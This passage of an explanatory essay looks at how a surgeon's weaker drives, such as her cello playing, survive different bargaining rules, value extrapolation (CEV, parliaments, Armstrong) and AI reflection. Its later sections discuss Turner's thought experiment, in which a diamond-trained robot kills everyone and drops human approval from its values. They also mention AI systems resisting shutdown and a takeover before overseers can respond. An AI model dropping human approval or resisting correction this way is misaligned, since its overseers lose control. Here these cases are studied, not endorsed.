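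If neither drive gets anything without an agreement, and every hour counts the same, she maximises

c^0.8 × m^0.2

This rule gives 80 hours to her career and 20 to the cello. Moving one more hour from her career to the cello would increase the cello's time by 5% and reduce her career's by 1.25%. Multiplied by the weights of 0.2 and 0.8, both changes come to 1%, so she has no reason to move the hour. If either drive gained nothing, the product would be zero, so the rule never shuts out a drive when both could gain.

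The cello does much worse if her career has a good fallback. For drives, failing to agree might mean that she settles nothing and drifts. Suppose that when she drifts she stays late at the hospital out of habit, which takes 60 hours, and wastes the other 40 on her phone. The expression becomes

(c − 60)^0.8 × m^0.2

The drives now share only the 40 hours that an agreement would save. Her career gets 60 hours plus 80% of those 40, or 92 in total, and the cello gets 8. If her career could take 90 hours without an agreement, the cello would get 2. As that number approaches 100, the cello's share falls to nothing, and the negotiated result becomes hard to distinguish from suppression.

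A weak drive gains a lot from a better fallback of its own. If the violist is so insistent that the surgeon plays for 10 hours even when she drifts, the cello gets those 10 hours plus a fifth of the remaining 30, for a total of 16. Without that fallback, the cello's weight would have to double to 0.4 for it to get 16 hours.

The cello also gains if her career's fallback gets worse. Suppose neglecting music leaves her so listless that drifting produces 40 useful hours of work instead of 60. The cello's share then rises from 8 hours to 12. The would-be musician in Alexander's summary does much the same by sabotaging a student's work for a test, though the listlessness has this effect even if it is not a tactic. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), an exposition of related ideas, leaves open what happens when the parties threaten each other. A rule that rewards a drive for the damage it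 does when ignored may predict behaviour well, but it is a doubtful guide to what the drive deserves. The same problem faces anyone who would use a parliament of values to settle what an extrapolated person wants, or who expects the shards of an AI system to trade.

### When the share becomes the next weight

The surgeon will have another 100 hours next season, but the weights of her drives may have changed by then, since a goal can lose value once a person stops pursuing it. As an extreme case, suppose each drive's share of one season's hours becomes its weight for the next.

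The odds in favour of her career start at 4 to 1. Under the square-root sum, each season squares them, so they rise to 16, 256 and then 65,536 to 1. Under Nash's rule with no fallbacks, they stay at 4 to 1. The table shows how much time the cello gets.

| Season | Square-root sum | Nash product, no fallbacks | Nash product, career can take 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 hours | 20 hours | 8 hours |
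| 2 | 23 minutes | 20 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 5.5 seconds | 20 hours | 1.3 hours |

A settlement that starts as a compromise can thus end up nearly eliminating the surgeon's music, even if she never decides to give it up. A rule that multiplies the drives' gains does not prevent this if her career can take most of the hours anyway.

The insistent violist does keep some hours for the cello. If the fallbacks stay at 10 hours for the cello and 60 for her career, the cello gets 16 hours in the first season and slightly less each season after that, but never less than about 14.3. In the long run, a few hours that she plays whatever happens protect the cello better than a large weight at the start.

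Real drives are more complicated than this example. Going without the cello might make her miss it more, which would raise its weight again. But the example shows why one decision that looks fair is weak evidence that a weaker drive will survive.

### Drives that want different things

So far, both drives have competed for the same hours. The weaker drive does better under the weighted sum when the two want different things. Suppose the surgeon has two free weeks, one in March, when the hospital sets its budgets, and one in August, when half the department is away and there is a summer school for string players.

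| | Value to her career | Value to the cello |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| August | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With weights of 0.8 for her career and 0.2 for the cello, the week in March is worth 0.72 if she spends it on her career and 0.04 if she spends it on the cello. The week in August is worth 0.08 for her career and 0.16 for the cello. Maximising the weighted sum therefore gives March to her career and August to the cello, so each drive gets the week that serves it better, even though her career counts four times as much.

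This supports the claim that many conflicts ease once a person finds out what each drive aims at. If the surgeon learns that August matters little to her ambition, either rule can give it to the cello. But the weighted sum does so only while her career has less than eight times the cello's weight. If the weights were 0.95 for her career and 0.05 for the cello, the sum would give both weeks to her career, while Nash's rule with no fallbacks would still give the cello half of August.

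### A committee whose members all have a veto

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, has modelled a mind without using weights. He compares it to a committee that changes course only if no member objects. Suppose the surgeon's two drives are the members, and she currently spends 70 hours on her career and 30 on the cello. Any other division of the 100 hours would give one drive fewer hours, so that drive would veto it and she keeps her current division. If she had started at 50 and 50, or at 100 and none, she would have stayed there too.

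A veto therefore protects what even a weak drive already has, but it doesn't help a drive that starts with nothing. If the surgeon discovers pottery at fifty, she can give it only the hours that serve neither of her other drives.

Her preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If she were indifferent between 70–30 and 60–40, a small bonus would persuade her to switch. But starting from 70–30, her career would veto 60–40 even with an extra half-hour of music. Had she started at 60–40, the cello would have vetoed a move to 70–30. We can't describe her choices by giving each option a single score and assuming that she always takes the higher one.

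Wentworth argued that anything that has incomplete preferences but can't be exploited behaves as if it were a committee whose members each have a veto. The same behavior can have other causes, though. A surgeon who never changes her weekly schedule might have two drives that can each veto a change, or she might just be set in her ways.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last, after Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. Soares published a version of their discussion as *A Stylized Dialogue on John Wentworth's Claims About Markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members can often do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Their example is two friends choosing a pizza, but the surgeon's Thursdays could have the same structure. A higher number means that a drive favors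 the option more.

| Thursdays | Career | Cello |
|---|---|---|
| On call at home, practising between calls | 2 | 1 |
| Playing in the hospital's charity concerts | 3 | 2 |
| The quartet | 1 | 3 |

Suppose she is on call and openings come up at random. If a place in the quartet opens, her career drive vetoes it. If she is already in the quartet and the hospital asks her to join the concerts, her cello drive vetoes that. Yet both drives prefer the concerts to being on call.

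So the two drives trade concessions. Her career drive allows a move from being on call to the quartet, and her cello drive allows a move from the quartet to the concerts. This gives her a complete ranking, with the concerts first, the quartet second and being on call last.

This could be a bad deal for the cello if the hospital asks her constantly and the quartet almost never has a place. Wentworth and Lorell address this by making the contract partly random. Each drive gives up its veto only with a certain probability, chosen so that she can expect to spend as many Thursdays with the quartet as before. The only expected change is that she is on call less and plays in more concerts, which both drives prefer. They conclude that such a committee has a reason to keep making contracts until it acts like a single agent with complete preferences.

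This contract should benefit the cello drive by that drive's own standards, so losing the veto does not mean being suppressed. However, many contracts might benefit both drives, and the argument does not determine which one would result. Wentworth and Lorell leave that as a bargaining problem, and the cello drive's share would again depend on its weight and its fallback.

They also list several weaknesses in their argument. The members ignore the future when they vote on an opening but plan ahead when they sign a contract. If they disagree about which openings are likely, there may be no set of probabilities that satisfies them both. They might also fail to agree on any contract. Drives face a further difficulty because nobody enforces the deal. Once the cello has let her leave the quartet, her career can start vetoing the quartet again.

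The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes that incomplete preferences could keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, objects in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee could avoid the loss just by looking ahead, without a contract. Under what he calls the Caprice Rule, a committee never follows one series of choices if another would be at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. If the surgeon can see that joining the quartet will lead to the concerts, she can join with that plan in mind. If she can't, she never learns what she missed, so she has no reason to change her preferences.

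Wentworth replied that people usually don't know which openings will come up. Thornley answered that they can estimate the chances and compare the prospects as a whole. But he accepted that an agent following his rule might gradually fill in its preferences as it made more choices, and might not mind doing so.

Thornley's rule would do little to protect the surgeon's cello playing. When both drives want the same 100 hours, any division that is better for one is worse for the other, so the rule allows every division. She could arbitrarily give all the hours to her career, season after season, without breaking the rule.

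### The case for geometric averaging

The weighted sum is a weighted arithmetic mean of the drives' utilities. If both fallbacks are zero, Nash's product is the weighted geometric mean of those utilities, which multiplies them instead of adding them. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks people add too readily. His essay series *Geometric Rationality* covers several techniques that use the geometric mean, including Nash's rule and a method for deciding how much money to bet.

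In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines someone who has to choose for a group without knowing which member she will be. A utilitarian would maximise the average utility, weighted by her chance of being each member, while an egalitarian would maximise the utility of whoever does worst. Both need a common scale to compare the members' utilities. Garrabrant shows that, given the weights and a zero point for each member, there is a scale on which the two make the same choice, and that this choice is the Nash bargaining solution.

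For the surgeon, that scale counts 80 hours of work as 1 and 20 hours of playing as 1. Every division of the 100 hours then has a weighted average of exactly 1, so a utilitarian would accept 80 and 20. An egalitarian would insist on it, because any other division puts one drive below 1. But the scale counts an hour of playing four times as much as an hour of work, and the only reason to use it is that it makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree.

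The economist John Harsanyi gave a good argument for adding in 1955. He proved that a group has to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences agree with theirs whenever they are unanimous, and if both the group and its members follow the standard axioms of rational choice. The geometric mean violates one of these axioms, *independence*, the requirement that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after the same chance of some third option is mixed into both.

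Suppose the surgeon has to give all 100 hours to one drive. Under the weighted sum, she chooses her career. The geometric mean is zero for either choice, since one drive gets nothing, so under Nash's rule she draws lots, with an 80% chance for her career and 20% for the cello. This violates independence, because an agent that satisfies it never prefers a gamble to each of its possible results.

Once she has drawn, though, one drive has everything, and by the same reasoning she would rather draw again. She might even pay repeatedly to do so. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that such an agent has to remember which gamble it has already taken and abide by the result. The surgeon would therefore have to keep to the bargain even after one of her drives has lost by it.

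Drawing lots also guarantees the cello only a one-in-five chance of getting any hours. Even if she could divide the hours, a draw would score as high as an 80–20 split under the rule, provided every hour counted the same. She has a reason to prefer the split only if each further hour given to a drive satisfies it less than the one before, as in the square-root example.

Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, applies the geometric mean to uncertain outcomes rather than to the members of a group. If the cello's prospects were averaged this way, the draw would have a value of zero, because it might leave no hours for the cello. A guaranteed 20 hours, or even two, would be better. This would protect a weak drive from gambles, but the rule would be extremely cautious, since any chance of getting nothing, however small, would make a gamble worthless.

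In another essay, *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant notes that maximising a geometric mean is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm. Someone who prefers adding could therefore also reach 80 and 20 by assuming that a drive's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its hours. So the choice between adding and multiplying matters less than it seems to, and the assumptions about how hours turn into satisfaction matter more.

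### Where the numbers come from

All of these results except the veto committee's depend on numbers that nobody knows how to measure. The weighted sum needs a common unit for the two drives. If an hour of playing satisfies the cello drive five times as much as an hour of work satisfies ambition, the cello's weight of 0.2 has the effect of 1.0, and the cello gets all 100 hours. Garrabrant admits he has no independent way to set the scale. He illustrates the danger with Cookie Monster, who gets so much utility from each cookie that a utilitarian should give him nearly everything. Egalitarians have a similar problem with Oscar the Grouch, whom almost nothing satisfies. A surgeon's perfectionism could resemble either character, because each hour of work might satisfy it greatly or hardly at all.

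Nash's rule needs no common unit, because multiplying one drive's utility by five multiplies every product by the same amount and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. But it still needs fallbacks and weights. With people, one could start by weighting everyone equally, but drives are hard to count. Under Nash's rule with equal weights and no fallbacks, the cello gets 50 of the surgeon's 100 hours if her career counts as one drive, but only 25 if it counts as three, towards money, reputation and her patients.

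She could set the weights by how strongly each drive pushes her, but that gives the stronger drive an advantage before the bargaining starts. If she sets them by how much she endorses each drive, the result may depend on which drive is active when she is asked. Setting them by how she has spent her time can lead to the shrinking shares in the table.

An observer also couldn't recover the weights from her behaviour. Suppose her diary shows 94.1 hours of work and 5.9 of playing the cello. That split fits a square-root sum in which her career counts four times as much as the cello. It also fits Nash's rule, either with the same weights if her career would have received about 70.6 hours without agreement, or with no fallbacks if her career counts sixteen times as much.

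Changing her circumstances would only partly distinguish the three accounts. If she had 200 free hours and her career's fallback stayed at 70.6, the second account predicts nearly 26 hours of playing, while the other two predict about 12. But those two, the square-root sum at four to one and the Nash product at sixteen to one, predict the same division however many hours she has, so changing her hours can't show whether her drives compete with diminishing returns, as in the sum, or bargain as very unequal parties, as in the product.

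## What value extrapolation would do to a person's minority values

Value extrapolation might show how much each drive matters to the surgeon, even if her diary can't. It would use a model of her that could read everything and think for a thousand years without being interrupted by work. But the model would start with the same two drives, and it might suppress one of them, as she might.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

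The AI theorist Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky then goes well beyond simple facts, asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". An AI would have to work this out from a model of each person's mind. He proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result.

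*Spread* is unpredictability. Someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow has some spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want the banana if he gets it and will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

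In his proposal for humanity, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. Preventing a specific outcome takes less agreement than producing one, and a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If the wishes are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

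This rule would protect the cello fairly well if it were applied to the surgeon's drives instead of to people. A helper wouldn't sell the cello, because her wish to play would count as a strong, clear objection to that specific act. But the helper wouldn't book her Thursdays for the quartet either, because her ambition would count as an objection to that. The helper would leave her as she is, much as Wentworth's committee of vetoes would.

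Yudkowsky applies the rule only between people, though. The AI extrapolates each person first, then compares the results. If the extrapolated surgeon no longer wants to play, she will not object. If she is still torn, her muddle makes her objections count for less.

Later in the same document, he also comes to doubt the rule as a way of settling conflicts between people. He worries that if the AI has to start by compromising, people will find it almost impossible to get rid of compromise, because they would have to compromise on how to do so. He therefore moves the rule to a list of features that people might later choose for their world.

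### Fred and Steve

A minority value is most at risk when extrapolation makes someone more the person they wish to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It then models a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

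The conclusion is surely right, but the last step supports it less than it seems to. A desire often looks strange to someone who has lost it, and the AI could also model a Fred with less conscience who might be embarrassed by his earlier scruples. The AI should reduce the hatred and not the conscience because Fred already wishes to be rid of his hatred. Yudkowsky makes this a general rule. Before extrapolating anything else, the AI works out which desires Fred would want it to take into account.

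The answer may depend on which drive is active, as with Alexander's button. With her application due on Friday, the surgeon might wish she cared less about music. If the AI took this wish as her picture of the person she wanted to be, it would model a surgeon who loved music less and looked back on the quartet with mild amusement. Playing the cello would then not be part of her volition, by the same reasoning that saved Steve.

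Yudkowsky could answer that Fred's wish to stop hating deepens over the years, while the surgeon's wish may be gone by Saturday. An AI that checked whether a wish lasts would avoid the crudest mistakes. But a busy head of department could sincerely wish for twenty years that she cared less about music, and her wish would pass the check.

Yudkowsky objects to giving an AI ten moral principles because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten might keep people safe but sacrifice their liberty. Extrapolation at least starts with all of a person's drives, but it may not keep them all.

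### The master and the slave

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed a test case for such methods, a simple agent with two parts. The *master*, which stands for the unconscious, wants health, sex, status and power. The *slave*, which stands for the conscious mind, controls what the agent says and does. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has made it want. The master can reward or punish the slave, or rewrite its values without its knowledge.

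For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory because mathematicians are admired. If circumstances change, the slave might suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy. It would sincerely say that it wanted power only to help people, but once it had power, it might lose interest in helping them.

Dai asks whose preferences an extrapolation should extract from this agent, and he has doubts about all three of his candidates.

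He first considers the agent as a whole, in which case the slave looks like a subroutine and its love of mathematics is only a means to the master's ends. But the slave is supposed to be the conscious part, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave also runs the agent from day to day and might overthrow the master, for instance by switching on an altruistic AI before the master could delete the slave's altruism.

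The second candidate is the slave alone. Its values keep changing, so the result would depend on when someone extracted them, and Dai thinks such randomness seems wrong. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that people often meet the person they love by chance and love them no less for it. This is a good reply to the complaint that the slave's values have arbitrary origins. The surgeon might have taken up the flute if the school had run out of cellos, and that is no reason to disregard her love of the cello. But the reply doesn't help to choose between the values the slave has on Monday and the conflicting values it has on Thursday.

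The last candidate is a compromise between the two parts. Dai took this to be Hanson's view in his dispute with Alexander, but said he wasn't sure he understood the reason for it.

One commenter argued on practical grounds that the master and the slave could both gain if the slave's values were closer to the master's. The master adjusts the slave's values slowly and imprecisely, and the slave can't anticipate the changes. Closer values would need adjusting less often. But the slave's sincere high-mindedness attracts allies, and greater honesty could drive some of them away.

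Another commenter accepted this for everyday life, but asked whether the slave would have any ethical obligation to respect the master's preferences if it could build a powerful AI or modify itself to take over completely before the master could respond. The reply was that neither part of a human mind can function without the other, so a complete takeover would require redesigning the mind, and it was hard to have reliable opinions about such a redesign.

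That reply doesn't cover the hard case, because extrapolation may well involve redesigning a mind, at least in a model. The parts have a practical reason to compromise only while each needs the other. Once that ends, the slave's case depends on the question Hanson left open with Alexander, whether such wishes deserve respect in themselves.

### When a drive can no longer resist

In a human being, a suppressed drive can cause problems. The surgeon who gives up music may become listless and do her job badly, and Bob burned out a second time. These problems are unpleasant, but they give people a chance to notice that they have settled a conflict between their drives badly.

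Someone who edits a model of the surgeon can avoid these problems by setting her love of music to zero. When he asks the edited surgeon what she wants, she will be neither listless nor tempted to go up to the loft. In bargaining terms, her career's fallback has risen to all 100 hours, so no deal that gives time to the cello can improve on it.

An AI could instead model the surgeon's next thirty years day by day, without changing her motives directly, so her drive to make music could still affect the result. If giving up music would make her miserable within three years, a good enough model would show it, and the modelled surgeon could change her mind. Yudkowsky's proposal seems to allow both methods, since he talks of extrapolating Fred's psychological growth and also of diminishing his hatred. Modelling a person's growth is much safer for a minority value than changing their motives directly.

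The real surgeon could also protest when somebody came to collect the cello. Yudkowsky thinks a protest like this should settle the matter between human beings, so a friend should stop if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He doesn't extend this rule to a very powerful AI, because one that always gave in could grant a disastrous wish. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the surgeon, whose wish to keep a cello isn't disastrous.

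### Different routes to different selves

Philosophers have long considered similar ideas, called *ideal advisor* theories. On these theories, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of her would advise her to pursue it. In 1994 David Sobel raised several objections to them, two of which apply directly to the surgeon.

Sobel argued that a person may be able to judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make her a biased judge of another. To advise the surgeon, her ideal self would have to know what it is like to spend twenty years running a department and twenty years playing in a quartet. She might find the quartet's arguments about bowing unbearably trivial if she ran the department first, or feel the same about budget meetings if she played first.

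She could live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work, because by then her outlook might be so different that remembering a life would be nothing like living it, and the shock of remembering so many could drive her mad.

He also suggested that an ideal advisor might think so little of an ordinary life that she would consider her real self better off dead. A milder version of this judgment would be enough to count against the surgeon's cello playing. An advisor who had played as well as anyone alive might find the surgeon's hour of carols pitiful, more or less as the surgeon's old teacher did. To avoid this, the advisor would have to judge the hour by how it feels to the surgeon.

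The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader objection in *On the limits of idealized values*. If a robot's goal were written in one place in its program, its builders could make it cleverer without changing the goal. A person's values aren't stored separately like this, but are tangled up with their beliefs and habits. There is also no independent record of their values to check the ideal self against, because the ideal self is supposed to determine what they really value.

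The result of extrapolating a person's values may depend on the order in which they learn things. Carlsmith describes a man who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency. The man moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might have ended up with quite different values, even if he eventually read all the same books.

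Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his ideal self has to read everything, it will read the novel, become an egoist, and regard the novel as a revelation. A person's approval of how their values changed is therefore a poor test of the process, because a brainwashed person could approve of the brainwashing.

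A commenter on the essay observed that a person isn't a single coherent entity, so different ways of idealising her could balance her conflicting desires differently. This is easier to see in a group, where whoever gains power early often shapes what happens next.

The experiments on deliberation only partly support this objection, because the shifts they found usually faded. The modelled values might also recover if the extrapolation paused between decisions, and Carlsmith allows that many routes could lead to roughly the same values. The danger is greater if each decision changes what the modelled surgeon does next. If she leaves the quartet in the first year, she will make few musical friends in the second, and by the tenth she may have nobody to play with.

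To guard against this, an AI could extrapolate her values a thousand times, with the books and experiences in a different order each time. If 300 of the resulting surgeons still wanted to play, Yudkowsky would call this "spread" and have the AI leave her options open. If only 20 did, the matter would look settled. The safeguard therefore protects the weakest values least, because they lose most consistently. The extrapolations can also share a bias. For example, if the modelled surgeon settles everything by listing reasons, a love that is hard to put into words may lose out every time.

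### A parliament of values

One remedy is to give each value its own representatives. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* dates this idea to 2009, when Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a 2016 proposal that adapted this to coherent extrapolated volition, with delegates for billions of extrapolated people.

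A simple majority vote would let the larger side win every time, so Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives a majority a reason to make concessions, since it could lose everything. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the person imagining the delegates can stipulate that they don't know this.

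If the surgeon's career has 80 delegates and the cello has 20, the career's delegates believe they have a 20% chance of losing all 100 hours. Whether the two sides will bargain depends on how satisfaction grows with hours. If it grows with the square root of the hours, the lottery is worth as much to the career's delegates as a guaranteed 64 hours, and as much to the cello's as a guaranteed 4. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the cello between 4 and 36 hours to the lottery. But if every hour adds the same satisfaction, no division is better than the lottery for both sides. If they fail to agree and each side votes for itself, the career's delegates win by 80 votes to 20 and the career gets all 100 hours.

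The parliament can therefore still lose a minority value if the bargaining fails or if it takes one question at a time. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that taking questions separately prevents delegates from giving up something they hardly care about in return for something they care about a great deal. The cello's delegates could lose both the week in March and the week in August, even though they would happily have conceded March to get August. Negotiating every decision in a person's life at once would solve this, but nobody could do it.

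The order in which the parliament compares options can also affect the outcome. Imagine that her career, her music and her son have equal numbers of delegates. Two-thirds of the delegates might prefer the department to the quartet, two-thirds the quartet to evenings at home, and two-thirds evenings at home to the department. If the parliament compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option introduced last wins, so the result could depend on the kind of accident of order that the parliament was meant to make up for.

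Carlsmith doubts that anyone could identify a single best set of parliamentary rules without already relying on some values. The hardest choice may be who gets a seat. Newberry and Ord can allocate seats by the probability that each moral theory is true, but a love of the cello can't be true or false. If seats depend on the strength of each drive, a drive weakened by years of neglect will have few. A value that disappears during extrapolation will have no seats if the delegates represent the surgeon as she is afterward.

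Giving delegates to every present desire would protect the cello, but it would also give them to Fred's hatred. With 5 delegates out of 100, the hatred would appear to have a 5% chance of getting Steve killed. Killing Steve would be so terrible that the hatred would gain influence, because the other delegates would give up a good deal to prevent his death, perhaps even letting Fred ruin Steve's business.

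### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, would start with smaller units than values. In his plan, an AI would infer a person's *partial preferences* and combine them into a single utility function, using assumptions and a method that people supply (Future of Life Institute, 2019). A partial preference is a simple comparison a person makes within her own picture of a situation. For instance, the surgeon might imagine next Thursday and prefer playing Beethoven to reading budgets.

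She also has preferences about her preferences, such as wishing that budgets bored her less. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Armstrong sorts all of these preferences by level and combines them from the top level down, updating how he combines them after each level.

This helps a minority value because the AI records the surgeon's wish to play as she has it now, rather than asking a much-altered version of her whether she still has it. Armstrong also expects the method to avoid some disasters, such as an AI concluding that it should end all meaningful human contact because people dislike pain and relationships can be painful. Most people's partial preferences clearly reject total loneliness, so the synthesis should reject it too.

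A love of the cello is less likely to survive extrapolation than a dread of loneliness. If the surgeon thinks about music only at rehearsals, she will form few partial preferences about it, and a method that counted them would give it little weight. The AI also considers higher-level preferences first, so if she wishes she minded missing rehearsals less, it could reduce the weight of her music before counting any preference for playing. Higher-level preferences could also protect the cello, if she would hate to become someone who never played. Carlsmith asks why wishes about desires should have such authority, when they are desires too. He adds that many people treat consistency as a reason to eliminate other values, though it could be just one value among many.

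The final step could also lose the cello if the utility function is a weighted sum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the more basic objection that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them both. A surgeon who can't say how many hours of surgery a Beethoven quartet is worth may never have had a figure in mind, in which case the synthesis would require making one up.

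### When losing a value corrects a mistake

Extrapolation ought to remove some minority values. The surgeon may slightly prefer trainees from the famous medical schools because she believes that the others make more mistakes. If the hospital's records show no difference, and she loses the preference when she sees them, extrapolation has corrected for a false belief, as it did when it gave Fred box B. Her preference depended on that belief, so losing it is not suppression.

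If she reads the records and still prefers the famous schools, she has a prejudice that the facts alone don't remove. She may have good reason to override it in order to be fair, and patients and trainees would have good reason to want her to. But her other values would then be defeating this one, and an honest account of the extrapolation would include that.

The same distinction can help with the cello. Suppose she learned that she had loved the violist's company all along, and that an evening together at the pub satisfied her just as well. Losing the wish to play would then correct a mistake about herself. It would not be a correction if she lost the wish because the model had spent forty years running departments. A change is more likely to be a correction if it follows from the same fact in whatever order she learns things than if it depends on which job she tried first.

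A value's strength doesn't show whether it is a mistake, and neither does the person's approval of it. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation will reveal which of today's ordinary practices are as wrong as slavery was. A slave owner's contempt for the people he owned may have been among his strongest attitudes, and his pity for them may have been faint and embarrassing to him because he saw it as weakness. If he could choose which desires his extrapolated self should take into account, he might leave out the pity.

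Carlsmith suggests that when a procedure would make a person give up something she cherishes, she can treat this as evidence against the procedure as well as against the value. The surgeon could do this only if she knew, before anyone sold the cello, which wishes the extrapolation had dropped and at what point.

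## What AI systems would keep when they reflect on their own values

Extrapolating the surgeon's values would require a model of her mind, but a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to examine and rewrite its own values directly. In 2022 several AI researchers argued about which values would survive that process. Nobody had built such a system, so they relied on thought experiments and comparisons with people.

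### Shards and the values handshake

Alex Turner, who had tried Internal Double Crux on himself, developed *shard theory* with Quintin Pope. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that training produces and certain contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In time these thoughts form a friendship shard.

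Shards are like drives, but most are much simpler. Pope and Turner estimated that a typical shard pursues a goal only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines a robot whose trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. He chose diamonds so that he wouldn't have to say what humans value before asking whether an AI system would keep a value. The robot learns to move towards a diamond when it sees one, then to solve mazes and win chess games with a diamond at the end. It develops a strong diamond shard and others, including shards for power, reward, games and human approval.

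As the robot gets better at predicting what will happen next, it has to predict its own behaviour too. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any. The robot learns which shards each situation activates, and discovers that they interfere with each other. For example, it may stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more, when it could have collected the hundred first and then come back to look at the one.

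Changing this habit would be a *Pareto improvement*, which makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Turner therefore expects the robot to replace its shards' separate influences with one utility function that applies everywhere. He calls this settlement a *values handshake*.

As with Wentworth and Lorell's contracts, the argument does not determine the terms of the handshake. In Turner's story, the human-approval shard could easily be left out. He says the handshake is among the shards active at the time. By then the robot has killed everyone, which Turner permits because the story is only about diamonds. That shard is weak and mainly active near humans, so nothing is left to activate it. Turner's examples of what the handshake serves include diamonds, power and victories at games, but not human approval.

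### Loud enjoyment and quiet unease

Nate Soares doubted that the robot would still want diamonds after it reflected. To become intelligent, it would need training in more than diamonds, and it would acquire shards for things like understanding the world and using its memory efficiently. Soares thought Turner had shown only that the robot would notice its shards. What it kept would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts between them.

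He gave two examples from human life. Most people probably care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one at a time, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by deciding to care more about people she cannot see, or by deciding that she ought to care no more about the people in front of her than about people she knows only as a number.

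In his other example, a person greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. Soares argued that we can't conclude that the enjoyment will survive reflection just because it is stronger than the unease. If he is right, it is as hard to predict that the strongest drive will suppress the rest as to predict that the drives will be reconciled.

Turner agreed that reflection seemed sensitive in some ways, and he wanted a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he did not think the outcome was a complete mystery. He replied that a drive's loudness is some evidence that it will be kept, because people are more likely to endorse something they often do and really enjoy. But loudness is not enough, because a shard can have a strong influence in one setting and none when the person reflects on which values to keep. Suppose a person's love of mockery is active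 only in the middle of an argument, while her kindness and empathy are active whenever she thinks about her life. She may then plan around the mockery and eventually get rid of it.

Turner distinguished this from competition for resources. A robot with one shard for making diamonds and another for making staples needs materials and energy for both, but making staples is not in itself bad for diamonds. If one kind of comet is better for staples and another for diamonds, the robot can satisfy both shards by using each comet for what suits it. The surgeon similarly gives March to her career and August to the cello. She couldn't divide her time between mockery and empathy in this way, because empathy opposes the mockery itself.

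This distinction explains why some weak values could survive, but it helps less when the resources are all alike. If every comet is equally good for diamonds and staples, the robot needs some other way to decide how many go to each. Turner's best guess was that a shard's influence on the final values would be roughly proportional to its strength once the shard passed some threshold of reflective endorsement. He doubted that his own urge to avoid spiders would noticeably affect his final values. On this guess, a shard below the threshold would get no comets, and one above it with a fifth of the total strength would get about a fifth of them, as the cello gets 20 hours under Nash's rule with no fallbacks.

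Turner's main reason for expecting the robot to go on making diamonds is simpler. If it makes most of its decisions by choosing the option that leads to more diamonds, it will reject any new utility function that leads to fewer. This is a good argument, but it applies only to values that already control the robot's decisions. The robot has much less reason to reject a utility function that leaves out human approval. Similarly, if the surgeon could rewrite her own values, she would keep her ambition but be no more likely to keep the cello.

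### The shards that do the reflecting

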